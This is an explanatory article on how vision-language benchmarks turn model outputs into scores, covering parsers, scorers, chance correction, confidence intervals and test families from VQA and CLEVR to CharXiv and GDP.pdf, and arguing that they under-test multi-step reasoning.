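# Benchmarks for vision-language models and why they under-test multi-step reasoning

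## What is a vision-language benchmark, and how does it turn answers into a score?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A vision-language benchmark is a fixed set of questions about images that researchers use to compare these models. Each item in the benchmark consists of a question, its image, an answer format and a reference answer. A model's accuracy is the percentage of items it gets right. Developers publish this figure with a new model, and leaderboards rank models by it. Every item counts equally towards accuracy, whether it takes one glance at the image or ten inferences that each depend on the one before.

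A vision-language benchmark uses a good deal of software to get from an image to a percentage score. Some of that software can change the score by twenty points even when the model's outputs are identical.

### How the model takes in an image

Software cuts text into short pieces called tokens, and a language model predicts them one at a time. To let the model take in pictures as well, developers usually add an image encoder, which divides a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). The layers of a neural network then mix information between patches, so that each patch's numbers also reflect its surroundings. A small connecting network converts the result into visual tokens, which are vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's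 tokens as a single sequence and generates its answer from both.

The number of visual tokens limits how much image detail reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation, Claude models use one token for every block of 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1,000 × 1,000 image uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Claude also has a maximum image size. Even at the higher of its two resolution tiers, the software shrinks a 3,840 × 2,160 image to 2,576 × 1,449 before the model receives it, which may make small print unreadable. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 uses one token for every 32 × 32 pixels, and according to *ResVision* (2026), counting gets worse once the objects in a picture outnumber the tokens.

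The number of visual tokens used per image affects scores more on some benchmarks than on others. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), increasing it from 280 to 1,120 raised the largest Gemma 4 model's score from 82.8 to 92.0 on InfographicVQA, a test of reading infographics, but only from 75.8 to 76.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level exam questions with images.

Some models have no separate image encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 passes raw image patches through a single matrix multiplication before the language model processes them. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, found that the language model's earlier layers do the encoder's work. They trained simple classifiers to pick the pictured concept out of 31 from the model's internal states. The classifiers were right 8.4% of the time at the input and 95.5% at layer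 21. This difference in design hardly matters for a benchmark, since every model gets the same image and question and returns text.

### One item, from prompt to score

An item in the style of MMAD, a benchmark for industrial inspection, has a photograph of a part, a question asking whether the part is defective, and the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The harness is the software around a model during a test, including any tools for cropping, measuring or running code. It combines the question, the options and an instruction into a prompt and sends it to the model with the image. A parser, usually a short pattern-matching rule, then searches the model's response for an option letter. The item scores 1 if the letter matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average score over all items.

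The layout of a multiple-choice prompt can change a model's score. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) wrote the same questions in 48 equivalent ways. They varied only the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around them and the separator between options, and they rotated the options so that position could not explain the result. On one dataset, the model LLaVA-OV went from second-lowest of seven to first, a difference of nearly 50 points. Part of the cause is that some models' software fuses the bracket and the letter of "(A)" into one token, so a bare "A" never appears in the input. Some of the other models had stable scores without the bare letter, but GPT-5.2 mini still ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% across layouts on V\*Bench, a test of fine detail in large photographs.

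The model's response may not contain an option letter. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered the question about the defective part with "The object is a nail." A human reader would record that as no answer. MMAD's own scorer picks the option closest in spelling, however weak the match, so it selects "Yes" and marks the item correct. A stricter scorer marks the response wrong. A third kind ignores the text and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters, so it could mark the item right or wrong.

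Hasan and Lwowski read the scoring code of eight published benchmarks and found that six of them fill in an answer when a response is unreadable, by choosing the option with the closest spelling, picking at random or defaulting to "yes". They then scored the same stored outputs under different rules. On MMAD, switching from the closest-spelling rule to counting unreadable responses as wrong lowered Pixtral-12B's score from 65.6% to 44.4% and Llama-3.2-11B's from 74.1% to 52.2%. Three other models always gave clean letters, so their scores did not change.

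Neither figure for Pixtral is accurate. Human readers checked 110 of the unreadable responses from these two models and found that only 23% committed to an option, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. Counting them all as wrong is also unfair, because 17% gave the right answer in words.

### Answer formats

Yes/no items are the easiest to grade and the easiest to guess. Random guessing gets half of them right, and a model that leans towards "yes" does well on the items whose answer is yes. Multiple choice lowers the guessing rate to 25% with four options or 10% with ten, but the options can hint at the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick answers from the options alone, without the question or the image. It scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, where guessing gives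 10%.

Short-answer items ask for a word or a number without listing options, so a model cannot pick the right option by chance, but the grader must recognise every acceptable wording. Free-form items are even harder to grade because they leave both length and wording open.

The choice of format can also change how models rank. Rosenthal and colleagues removed the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets and compared the model rankings with and without them. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on another test with high-resolution images, and 0.09 on the general-knowledge set A-OKVQA. With only seven models, a few swapped places change tau a lot, so the exact values deserve little weight. Still, a multiple-choice ranking is a poor guide to open-ended performance on at least some material.

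### Scorers

Exact match compares the model's output with the reference answer character by character. It works well for numbers but rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A list of accepted answers helps only when it includes the model's wording. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a text-only test, reports that during development many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing from its list.

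Rule-based extraction, the parser described above, tolerates some surrounding text, but small details in its rules can change scores substantially. The parser for the ScienceQA benchmark accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." When Hasan and Lwowski allowed both, Llama's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3%. Models that reason before answering often restate the options first, so the score can also depend on which letter the parser keeps. Some of MMAD's scripts keep the first letter they find and others keep the last, and the same outputs from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking score 68.9% with one and 78.4% with the other.

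A careful rule for extracting answers can work well. *StemBind* (2026), a benchmark of abstract visual reasoning, looks first for an answer inside a fixed tag and marks a response wrong if it gives several letters or none. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *ASTERISM* from items in 19 multi-image benchmarks. They fix an answer format for each item and take the last explicit answer in that format, and a human annotator agreed with their scorer on 599 of 600 outputs. When they rescored the same outputs of 21 models with the official code of eight benchmarks, accuracy on a benchmark shifted by up to 17.5 points, and up to 25 of the 210 pairs of models changed order. Hasan and Lwowski saw no robust reordering when they changed only the treatment of unreadable responses, so the reversals in *ASTERISM* probably come from the parsers.

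Unreadable responses are mainly a problem with small models. Among the text models in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the parser failed on 47.4% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama's responses to the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, but on 1.3% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma's. The models in Hasan and Lwowski's audit had at most 12 billion parameters, so its 22-point figure should not be assumed to apply to the scores of the strongest models of late 2026. Those models do reason at length, though, so the problem of which letter the parser keeps applies fully to them too.

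The remaining option is to use a language model as a judge. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether it sees the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on hard problems from MATH, a text benchmark whose answers a program can check, and measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer. Grading a multiple-choice version of the same problems scored just 0.26, mostly because it credited the tested model with problems that it could not solve without the options. Comparison with a reference is now common practice. For example, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, lists a language model that checks equality as the scorer for the open answers of HLE-Diamond,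 a test of expert questions. The judge's accuracy still depends on the quality of its reference and instructions, and a wrong or incomplete reference answer will cause grading errors, as it does with exact match.

### Correcting for chance, and for the number of items

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. If c is the accuracy of pure guessing, the model's accuracy will be a = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

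(a − c) / (1 − c)

Guessing scores 0 on this scale and a perfect result scores 1. An accuracy of 30% on four-option items becomes (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.07. The correction matters most when tests differ in their number of options. The options-only model of Chandak and colleagues got 39% on MMLU, a text benchmark with four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Corrected for chance, those scores are about 0.19 and 0.34.

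The formula assumes that a model guesses whenever it does not know the answer. Pixtral scored 44.4% on the two-option items of MMAD, which the formula converts to −11%. The model seems to do worse than random guessing because some of its responses contained no answer.

The other formula concerns luck in the choice of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers might have asked. With n items, the standard error of an accuracy a is then:

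√( a(1 − a) / n )

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score. For a score of 89% on 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1 point, so the interval extends about 2 points either way. Cho and colleagues report a best score of 68% on ASTERISM-Lite, a hard subset of ASTERISM with 400 items, and the interval for that score extends about 4.6 points either way. Halving an interval takes four times as many items. Correcting for chance also widens the interval by a factor of 1/(1 − c), so if the 7% above came from 1,000 items, its interval would extend nearly 4 points either way.

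Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same items, because both tend to fail on the hard ones. If they scored 89% and 91% on separate random sets of 1,000 items, the gap would need to exceed about 2.6 points to stand out from noise. If they answered the same 1,000 items and their results had a correlation of 0.5, Miller's paired formula would lower that threshold to about 1.9 points, just under the 2-point gap. Related items make scores less certain. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. An image benchmark that asks several questions about each picture has the same structure.

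### Terms that recur with scores

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. For example, if two models score 97% and 98% on 1,000 items, their confidence intervals overlap. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) see saturation as the main reason for new benchmarks, since each generation of models saturates the tests built for the previous one.

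Contamination occurs when benchmark items or their answers appear in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Google DeepMind reports filtering benchmark material out of Gemma 4's training data, but outsiders can rarely check such filtering.

A blind control is a run of the benchmark with the images removed, to see how much a model can answer from the text alone. Cho and colleagues remove the images by turning each one uniformly gray, which leaves the prompt and input layout unchanged.

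Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Gemma 4 has a simple version, a thinking mode that users can switch on. A score means little unless it is reported with this setting and a description of the harness, including any tools the model can use. For example, the largest Gemma 4 model went from 19.5% to 26.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, once it could use a search tool.

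The main families of vision-language benchmarks differ in the ability that their makers set out to test.

| Family | Examples | Ability it claims to test |
|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering | VQA, GQA | Answering everyday questions about a picture |
| Text, documents and charts | InfographicVQA, OmniDocBench | Reading print, page layout and plotted values |
| Hallucination | POPE | Reporting only what is in the image |
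| Robustness | Altered copies of existing items | Keeping the right answer when the image or wording changes slightly |
| Broad suites | MMBench, SEED-Bench | Many separate skills of perception and reasoning |
| Exam-style tests | MMMU, MMMU-Pro | Solving academic problems that come with an image |
| Visual puzzles | *StemBind* | Finding a rule in an image and applying it |

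## What do visual question answering tests measure?

Visual question answering is the oldest family in the table above, and it gave later benchmarks their basic form: a picture, a question in ordinary language and a short answer. For the best-known test, *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to write three questions about each of 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes. The workers had to imagine a smart robot that could already recognize objects, places and facial expressions, and write questions that it couldn't answer but any person looking at the picture could. Some questions need only a glance ("What color is the shoe?"), while others need knowledge ("How many calories are in this pizza?").

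### The VQA scoring rule

Ten other workers answered each question, because people may reasonably describe the same thing as "white", "tan" or "off-white". The scorer puts all answers in lower case, strips punctuation and articles, and compares the model's answer with the ten human ones by exact match. The basic rule is:

score = min(number of matching annotators / 3, 1)

To keep model scores comparable with human ones, the scorer leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, applies the rule to the other nine and averages the ten results. Suppose a model answers "tan" and two of the ten annotators wrote "tan". In two of the ten rounds, the scorer leaves out one of them, so one match remains and the answer scores 1/3. In the other eight, both matches remain and it scores 2/3. The final score is (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.3 for one matching annotator, 0.9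 for three and 1 for four or more.

People scored 83.3% overall under this rule. They scored 95.8% on yes/no questions but only 72.7% on questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that exact matching explains part of the difference.

### Language priors and the repair in VQA v2

The best of the first models scored 58.2%, compared with 83.3% for people who could see the picture. However, a version of the model that received only the question still scored 50.4%. People who answered without the picture scored 40.8%. The text-only model beat them because it had learned which answers were common in the dataset.

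A language prior is a regularity that lets a model guess well from the wording of the question. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives several examples. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. The workers who wrote the questions could see the photograph, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one.

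Goyal and colleagues tried to keep models from scoring well by guessing. For each question, they found a second photograph that was similar to the first but had a different answer. "Is the man standing?" might go with one picture of a man standing and another of a man sitting. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer twice and gets at least one wrong. To find the second picture, software selected the 24 most similar photographs, and a worker chose one for which the question still made sense but the old answer was wrong. Ten new workers then answered the question for that picture.

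The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. The strongest model in the study, trained on the original data, scored 60.4% on the original questions but 54.2% on the balanced ones. The text-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. Retraining on all of v2 raised the strongest model to 59.1%, but the text-only model only to 43.0%. Accuracy was much lower when a model had to get both halves of a balanced pair right. Another model, with an ordinary accuracy above 50%, did so only 17.7% of the time, even after training on balanced data.

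The repair was incomplete. Workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions, sometimes because one is hard to find, as with a banana that is not yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the new annotators' most common answer was the same as the old one. A text-only model could still score 67% on v2's yes/no questions. Models had to use the picture more often, but because the questions were unchanged, they did not need longer chains of inference.

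### CLEVR: long questions about simple scenes

A test with much longer chains appeared in the same month as VQA v2. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) used computer graphics instead of photographs. Its software placed three to ten objects at random positions and rendered a picture. Every object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and eight colors. Because the software placed the objects, it also had a complete description of each scene, called a scene graph, which records the objects, their properties and their spatial relations.

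The software also generated almost a million questions for the 100,000 pictures. Each question has a functional program, a series of simple operations that a computer can run on the scene graph to get the answer. To write each question, the software fills in one of 90 program templates and turns the result into English with a matching sentence template.

One of the longest sample questions is whether there are as many brown rubber objects to the right of the small brown object as there are gray rubber cylinders to the left of the large cyan metal cylinder. Its program has two branches:

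- **First count, 8 operations:** take all objects → keep the small ones → keep the brown ones → check that exactly one is left → take everything to its right → keep the brown ones → keep the rubber ones → count.
- **Second count, 11 operations:** take all objects → keep the large ones → keep the cyan ones → keep the metal ones → keep the cylinders → check that exactly one is left → take everything to its left → keep the gray ones → keep the rubber ones → keep the cylinders → count.

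A twentieth operation compares the two counts. In the sample picture they are equal, so the answer is "yes".

Johnson and colleagues designed the questions to limit guessing. For each template, the software discarded questions until the answers were spread roughly evenly. It also rejected questions with a redundant part, such as one about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when the scene has only one cube. Some questions still allowed shortcuts. One sample scene contains a cylinder and two brown cubes, and the question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The full program has seven operations, but because both cubes are brown, a model can ignore the cylinder and answer correctly with only four. Johnson and colleagues call this number the question's effective size. On questions about an object's properties, the accuracy of early models fell as the effective size grew but did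 not depend on the full length of the program.

### How specialised networks mastered CLEVR

People answered 92.6% of CLEVR questions correctly. The first models scored far lower, but networks designed for the task exceeded the human score within months. The scores below come from comparisons in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) and *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018).

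| System | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for each type of question | 41.8% |
| Network that receives only the question | 46.8% |
| Network that combines question and image | 52.3% |
| The same with attention to parts of the image, the best at release | 68.5% |
| People | 92.6% |
| Relation Network (2017) | 95.5% |
| Program-generating network (2017) | 96.9% |
| FiLM (2018) | 97.6% |
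| MAC (2018) | 98.9% |
| NS-VQA (2018) | 99.8% |

The best model at release scored 52.3% on questions about whether two objects share a property, where guessing gives 50%. The Relation Network of Santoro and colleagues reached 97.1% on the same questions because comparison is part of its design. It divides the image into a grid of cells and applies one small network, g, to every pair of cells oᵢ and oⱼ together with the question q. It then adds up the results, and a second network, f, turns the sum into an answer:

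answer = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017), by CLEVR's creators, trains one network to translate the question into a program. Each operation has its own small network, and software connects these networks in the order the program specifies. The 96.9% accuracy in the table required training on the correct programs for all 700,000 training questions, but 18,000 programs were enough for 95.4%.

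Yi and colleagues went further and wrote the operations in Python. They used neural networks only to list the objects in the picture and to translate the question into those operations, starting from 270 example programs. This system scored 99.8%, so a short library of hand-written functions can do all the inference that CLEVR requires. The rest of the task is recognizing a small visual vocabulary and parsing English written from templates. *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (2017) lists only 28 possible answers: "yes" and "no", the numbers from 0 to 10, and 15 words for sizes, colors, shapes and materials.

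These systems had also trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the generator that produced the test. The program-generating network did much worse when the test differed from its training data. When Johnson and colleagues trained it only on shorter questions, it scored 95.9% on those and 55.3% on longer ones, apparently because it had learned to write short programs. When they swapped the colors of cubes and cylinders between training and testing, its score fell from 96.6% to 73.7%. On questions that people wrote about CLEVR pictures, it scored 54.0%, or 66.6% after extra training on such questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) also lists CLEVR's small variety of objects as a reason models can overfit it.

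CLEVR, released in 2016, came close to being a pure test of multi-step reasoning. Questions in such a test require many inferences that build on one another, but little specialist knowledge and only easy perception, and they can't be answered by a shortcut. However, CLEVR's world was small enough that a model could learn all of it from the training questions. A general model that had never trained on CLEVR would not have this advantage, but the data have been public for years, so it is hard to rule out that a model has seen them in training.

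### GQA: generated questions about real photographs

In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) applied CLEVR's method to photographs. Software cannot identify everything in a photograph, so they started from Visual Genome, a collection of images that people had described by hand. According to *Visual question answering* (2025), a Visual Genome image has on average 35 labelled objects and 21 relations between pairs of objects. Hudson and Manning cleaned up these records of objects and relations, called scene graphs, and generated 22 million questions from them. To weaken language priors, they then removed some of the questions with the most common answers within each question type, which left a balanced set of 1.7 million.

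A typical program is short. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program finds the tables, selects the white one, finds the apple on it and returns the apple's color. There are 1,878 possible answers, compared with 28 in CLEVR.

People scored 89.3% on GQA, and a network given only the questions scored 41.1%. MAC, which had reached 98.9% on CLEVR, scored 54.1% on GQA. Longer reasoning chains cannot explain this drop, because GQA questions mostly require fewer steps than CLEVR questions. GQA's photographs and more varied language are more likely causes, and two of Hudson and Manning's experiments support this. MAC's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 59.7% when it received programs instead of the English questions, and it also rose when it received scene graphs instead of images. The number of steps still mattered within GQA, where one-step questions were the easiest.

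GQA also has a consistency metric, which makes use of the fact that some answers follow from others. If there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, then the plate is to the right of the apple. Let Q be the set of questions that a model answered correctly, and let E(q) be the questions whose answers follow from question q and its answer. Then:

consistency = average, over all q in Q, of the model's accuracy on E(q)

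People scored 98.4% for consistency and the best model, MAC, scored 81.6%, which means MAC contradicted its own correct answers in nearly one case in five. A network that saw only the questions, not the images, scored 68.7%. The metric helps expose lucky guesses, but it is a weak test of long reasoning because many of the follow-up questions require only one short inference from the original answer.

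### OK-VQA and A-OKVQA: questions that need outside knowledge

Test designers can also make questions harder by requiring more outside knowledge. The original VQA already required some. Agrawal and colleagues showed 10,000 of its questions to ten raters each, and for 47% of the questions, at least three raters thought common sense was necessary. Every question in OK-VQA (2019) is about a photograph and requires a fact from outside the picture. Its successor, A-OKVQA (2022), covers a broader mix of common sense and world knowledge, and has both multiple-choice and free-answer versions. Many of these questions mainly require recognizing something and recalling a fact about it. A model may fail because it lacks the fact, so a low score does not show that it failed at multi-step reasoning.

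### How many steps a typical question needs

VQA v2 questions don't come with programs whose operations can be counted, but Hudson and Manning classified only 3% of the questions as compositional, compared with 52% in GQA. A typical VQA v2 question therefore needs about one operation once the model has found the right object, while most GQA questions need two or three.

CLEVR's operation counts look far higher, but each operation is very small. The 96 randomly chosen sample questions in Johnson and colleagues' paper have between 4 and 20 operations, with a median of 11. One 11-operation question is whether the blue metal object and the green metal object have the same shape. Its program uses five operations for each object and one for the comparison, while a person would describe the task as two look-ups and a comparison.

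Reasoning depth, the number of inferences that depend on one another, is lower still. The two look-ups do not depend on each other, so the depth of that question is about 2. The 20-operation question above has a depth of about 4: find the reference object, pick out the matching objects beside it, count them, and compare the counts. Another sample question has a depth of about 5 because the model must use one object to find a second, and the second to find a third, before counting. As a rough estimate, reasoning depth is 1 or 2 in VQA v2, 2 or 3 in GQA, and between 2 and 5 for most of CLEVR.

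### Where these tests stand now

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Cognition*, judge that vision-language models perform near or above human level on visual question answering. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj place VQA and GQA in a period that ended around 2020, and consider broad suites such as MMBench and exam-style tests such as MMMU the current frontier. Laboratories' reports show the same shift. For example, the image results quoted earlier from Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 report are for infographics and university-level exam questions.

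High VQA scores are hard to interpret. People scored only 83.3% on the original test, probably in part because they worded their answers differently, so a model that scores higher may just be good at predicting the annotators' most common wording.

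## What do tests of reading text, documents and charts measure?

Tests of text, documents and charts measure whether a model can read an image and use what it has read, which VQA and GQA mostly leave out. Everyday photographs contain little writing. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) reports an average of at most 13 words per image in earlier question sets built on photographs, and about 183 per page in its own set of scanned documents. The table gives a question of the kind each test contains.

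| Test | Images | Typical question | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (2019) | Photographs with text in them | What is the brand of this camera? | Agreement with ten annotators |
| DocVQA (2020) | Scanned business documents | What date is on the seal at the top of the letter? | ANLS, based on edit distance |
| ChartQA (2022) | Mostly bar, line and pie charts | How much higher is the bar for 2019 than the bar for 2015? | Exact match for words, 5% tolerance for numbers |
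| OCRBench (2024) | Signs, receipts, forms, handwriting | What is the total on this receipt? | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
| CharXiv (2024) | Charts from research papers | What is the label of the x-axis? Which method improves most from start to finish? | Language model as judge |

### Finding a value and copying it

TextVQA has more than 45,000 questions about 28,000 photographs and scores answers by the same ten-annotator rule as the original VQA test. Reading the brand name off a camera, for example, takes a single look-up, although the letters may be small, curved or partly hidden.

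DocVQA has 50,000 questions about 12,767 pages from an archive of industry documents, mostly from 1960 to 2000. Mathew and colleagues told workers to write only questions that the text on the page could answer, and to copy the answer word for word. The sample questions about one letter ask for a ZIP code (80202), the date on a seal (23 sep 1970) and the name of a company. When the researchers ran commercial text-recognition software over the test pages, 87% of the answers appeared in its output as an unbroken string.

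The hard part is finding the right string. Choosing a random word from the page gives an accuracy of 0.6%, and always giving the most common answer in the training data gives 0.9%. A model has to distinguish the date of a letter from a date beside a seal, or match a number to the correct row of a table. It then only has to transcribe the string, so the question has a reasoning depth of 1 or 2.

OCRBench tests several kinds of reading, including recognizing single words, extracting a field from a form and transcribing a handwritten formula. OCRBench v2 (2025) adds items on locating text in the image and reasoning about it. In *GDP.pdf*, Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) class both versions as tests of how well a model reads a page rather than whether it can use the page to do a job. Benchmarks with other aims can also require reading. For example, some MMMU-Pro items put the whole exam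 question inside the image.

### ANLS and the 5% tolerance

Mathew and colleagues wanted a scorer that would forgive small reading errors, since no text-recognition system is perfect. They chose ANLS, short for average normalized Levenshtein similarity. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For a model's answer p and a reference answer r:

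d = Levenshtein distance between p and r / length of the longer string

score = 1 − d if d < 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If an item has several reference answers, the scorer takes the best match. ANLS is the average over all items.

Suppose the reference is "Acme Ltd." and the model answers "Acme Ltd". They differ by one character, the full stop, and the longer string has nine characters, so the score is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. Exact match would give 0. If the model answers just "Acme", five characters are missing. The distance is 5/9, or 0.56, which is over the threshold, so the answer scores 0.

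The same leniency gives wrong answers partial credit. A model that reads the ZIP code 80202 as 80203 scores 0.8, and one that reads "23 sep 1970" as "23 sep 1979" scores 0.91. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) therefore warns that a higher ANLS may not mean more exact answers. People scored 0.981 on DocVQA by ANLS and 94.4% by exact match.

Charts need a different kind of leniency, because nobody can read the exact height of an unlabelled bar. ChartQA's metric, relaxed accuracy, accepts a number p if it lies within 5% of the reference r:

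|p − r| ≤ 0.05 × |r|

If the reference answer is 40, any answer from 38 to 42 counts as correct. If it is 0, only 0 is correct, and answers in words must match the reference exactly, ignoring capitalization.

A fixed percentage tolerance works badly for some answers. If the answer is the year 2015, the 5% rule accepts anything from 1915 to 2115. ChartQAPro, a harder successor, therefore requires an exact match for years, according to the scoring rules in *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025). The percentage can also be too generous for measurements. Surge AI, a data vendor that builds its own benchmarks, uses a pediatric growth chart to ask how tall a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile is. The answer is 100.5 cm, and its experts accept 100 to 101 cm, while the 5% rule would accept about 95.5 to 105.5 cm.

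### Combining several values

Some chart questions require reading only one number, which may be printed on the chart. Others require a calculation, such as subtracting one bar's value from another's to find how much higher it is. The reasoning depth is still only about 2, as with CLEVR's question about whether two objects have the same shape. A ChartQA score averages over both types of question, so it cannot show which type a model gets wrong.

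ChartQA's images are also very similar because they come from four websites. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested whether this inflated scores. They took 174 questions from ChartQA and two older chart tests, then wrote new questions about the same charts. The score of SPHINX V2, an open model trained on data from such tests, fell from 63.2% to 28.7%. Most other open models also scored lower on the new questions, while the proprietary models scored about the same as before.

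Wang and colleagues then built CharXiv, which scores reading and reasoning separately. It has 2,323 charts that graduate students picked from research papers in eight subjects. Each chart comes with four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. The descriptive questions follow 19 templates and cover titles, axis labels, legends, counts and simple patterns. One in four descriptive questions has no answer, for example because the chart has no title, and the model has to recognize this. The reasoning questions are handwritten and require comparison, estimation or calculation, but not specialist knowledge or the paper's text.

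These were the results in 2024:

| | Descriptive questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, the best model | 84.5% | 47.1% |
| InternVL Chat V1.5, the best open model | 58.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o without the chart | 19.9% | 10.8% |

GPT-4o was about 8 points behind people on descriptive questions and 33 points behind on reasoning questions. The last row is a blind control, which shows that few answers could be guessed from the question alone.

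On the reasoning questions, GPT-4o had more trouble with numbers it had to work out than with numbers it could copy from the chart. It got 47.8% right when the answer was a number written on the chart, and 34.5% when the answer was a number that might not appear there. People scored about the same on both, at 84.9% and 83.4%.

However, the split does not cleanly separate seeing from reasoning. Models often have to estimate a number that is missing from the chart from the position of a curve, which takes sharper vision as well as an extra step. Some descriptive questions were also very hard for the models, such as those that required counting all the labelled ticks on both axes. People got 92.9% of these right and GPT-4o 59.8%, while 20 of the 24 models scored below 10%. Counting ticks takes almost no inference, so the failures were probably in perception or in keeping count. Wang and colleagues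 also found that every model with good reasoning scores had good descriptive scores, but not the reverse, so reading the chart was necessary for reasoning about it but not enough. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, scored 54.4% on descriptive questions and 22.8% on reasoning.

### Which of these tests are saturated

CharXiv's large reasoning gap has closed. Surge AI puts frontier models at around 90% on CharXiv, and the data company Mercor lists 94.6% for GPT-5.5, 94.1% for Qwen 3.8-Max and 93.4% for GPT-5.4. Mercor doesn't say which type of question its figures cover, but developers commonly report scores on the reasoning questions. Even if each figure covers all 2,323 reasoning questions, its 95% confidence interval extends about 1 point either way, so the test barely separates the three models. On descriptive questions, the score aggregator Wizwand lists 92.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in November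 2025, already level with people.

A score above the human 80.5% does not show that a model reads charts better than people do. Wang and colleagues suspect that mistakes by participants and the automatic grader lowered the human score. But Surge AI thinks that many of the models' remaining errors are errors in the reference answers.

Part of the models' improvement may not carry over to new charts. Mercor wrote a private extension of CharXiv, on which the same three models score between 82.7% and 82.9%, 11 or 12 points lower than on the original. Contamination would explain the drop, but so would harder questions, and we can't tell which is the cause from the scores alone.

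Surge AI judges that ChartQA was largely solved by models of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generation, and that reading printed labels in general is also largely solved. Surge AI has an interest in calling older tests finished, but developers' choices of which tests to report are consistent with its view. In June 2026, Anthropic still reported results on CharXiv's reasoning questions and ChartQAPro, but none on TextVQA, DocVQA, ChartQA or OCRBench. By September, Anthropic had dropped CharXiv and ChartQAPro as well, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

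Surge AI attributes the high scores partly to short reasoning chains, because a typical item in the older tests requires reading one value, or perhaps adding two. Its replacement, Chartography, has 100 items on specialist graphics such as survival curves, wind roses and contour maps. The best score at its release was 45%. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 42.6% on it unaided and 86.2% with tools for cropping and analyzing the image, so a low score partly reflects the harness.

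### GDP.pdf: questions from professional work

GDP.pdf tests models on files that people handle at work, such as leases, insurance policies, datasheets and floor plans, rather than on single pages and charts. Professionals in ten fields wrote its 100 items, and each model receives the original PDF. Garre and colleagues kept an item only if at least two frontier models made a serious error on it, so the scores describe performance on deliberately difficult cases, not office work in general.

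One item asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The model must sort a multi-page table by date, but a footnote changes Mastercard's date, which removes it from the first five. Most models ignored the footnote. Another item asks how many windows of the most prominent type are on the first floor of a building. The model must find the most common type in the window schedule, match it to labels on the floor plan and count them. If it misreads the schedule, its answer will be wrong even if it counts perfectly.

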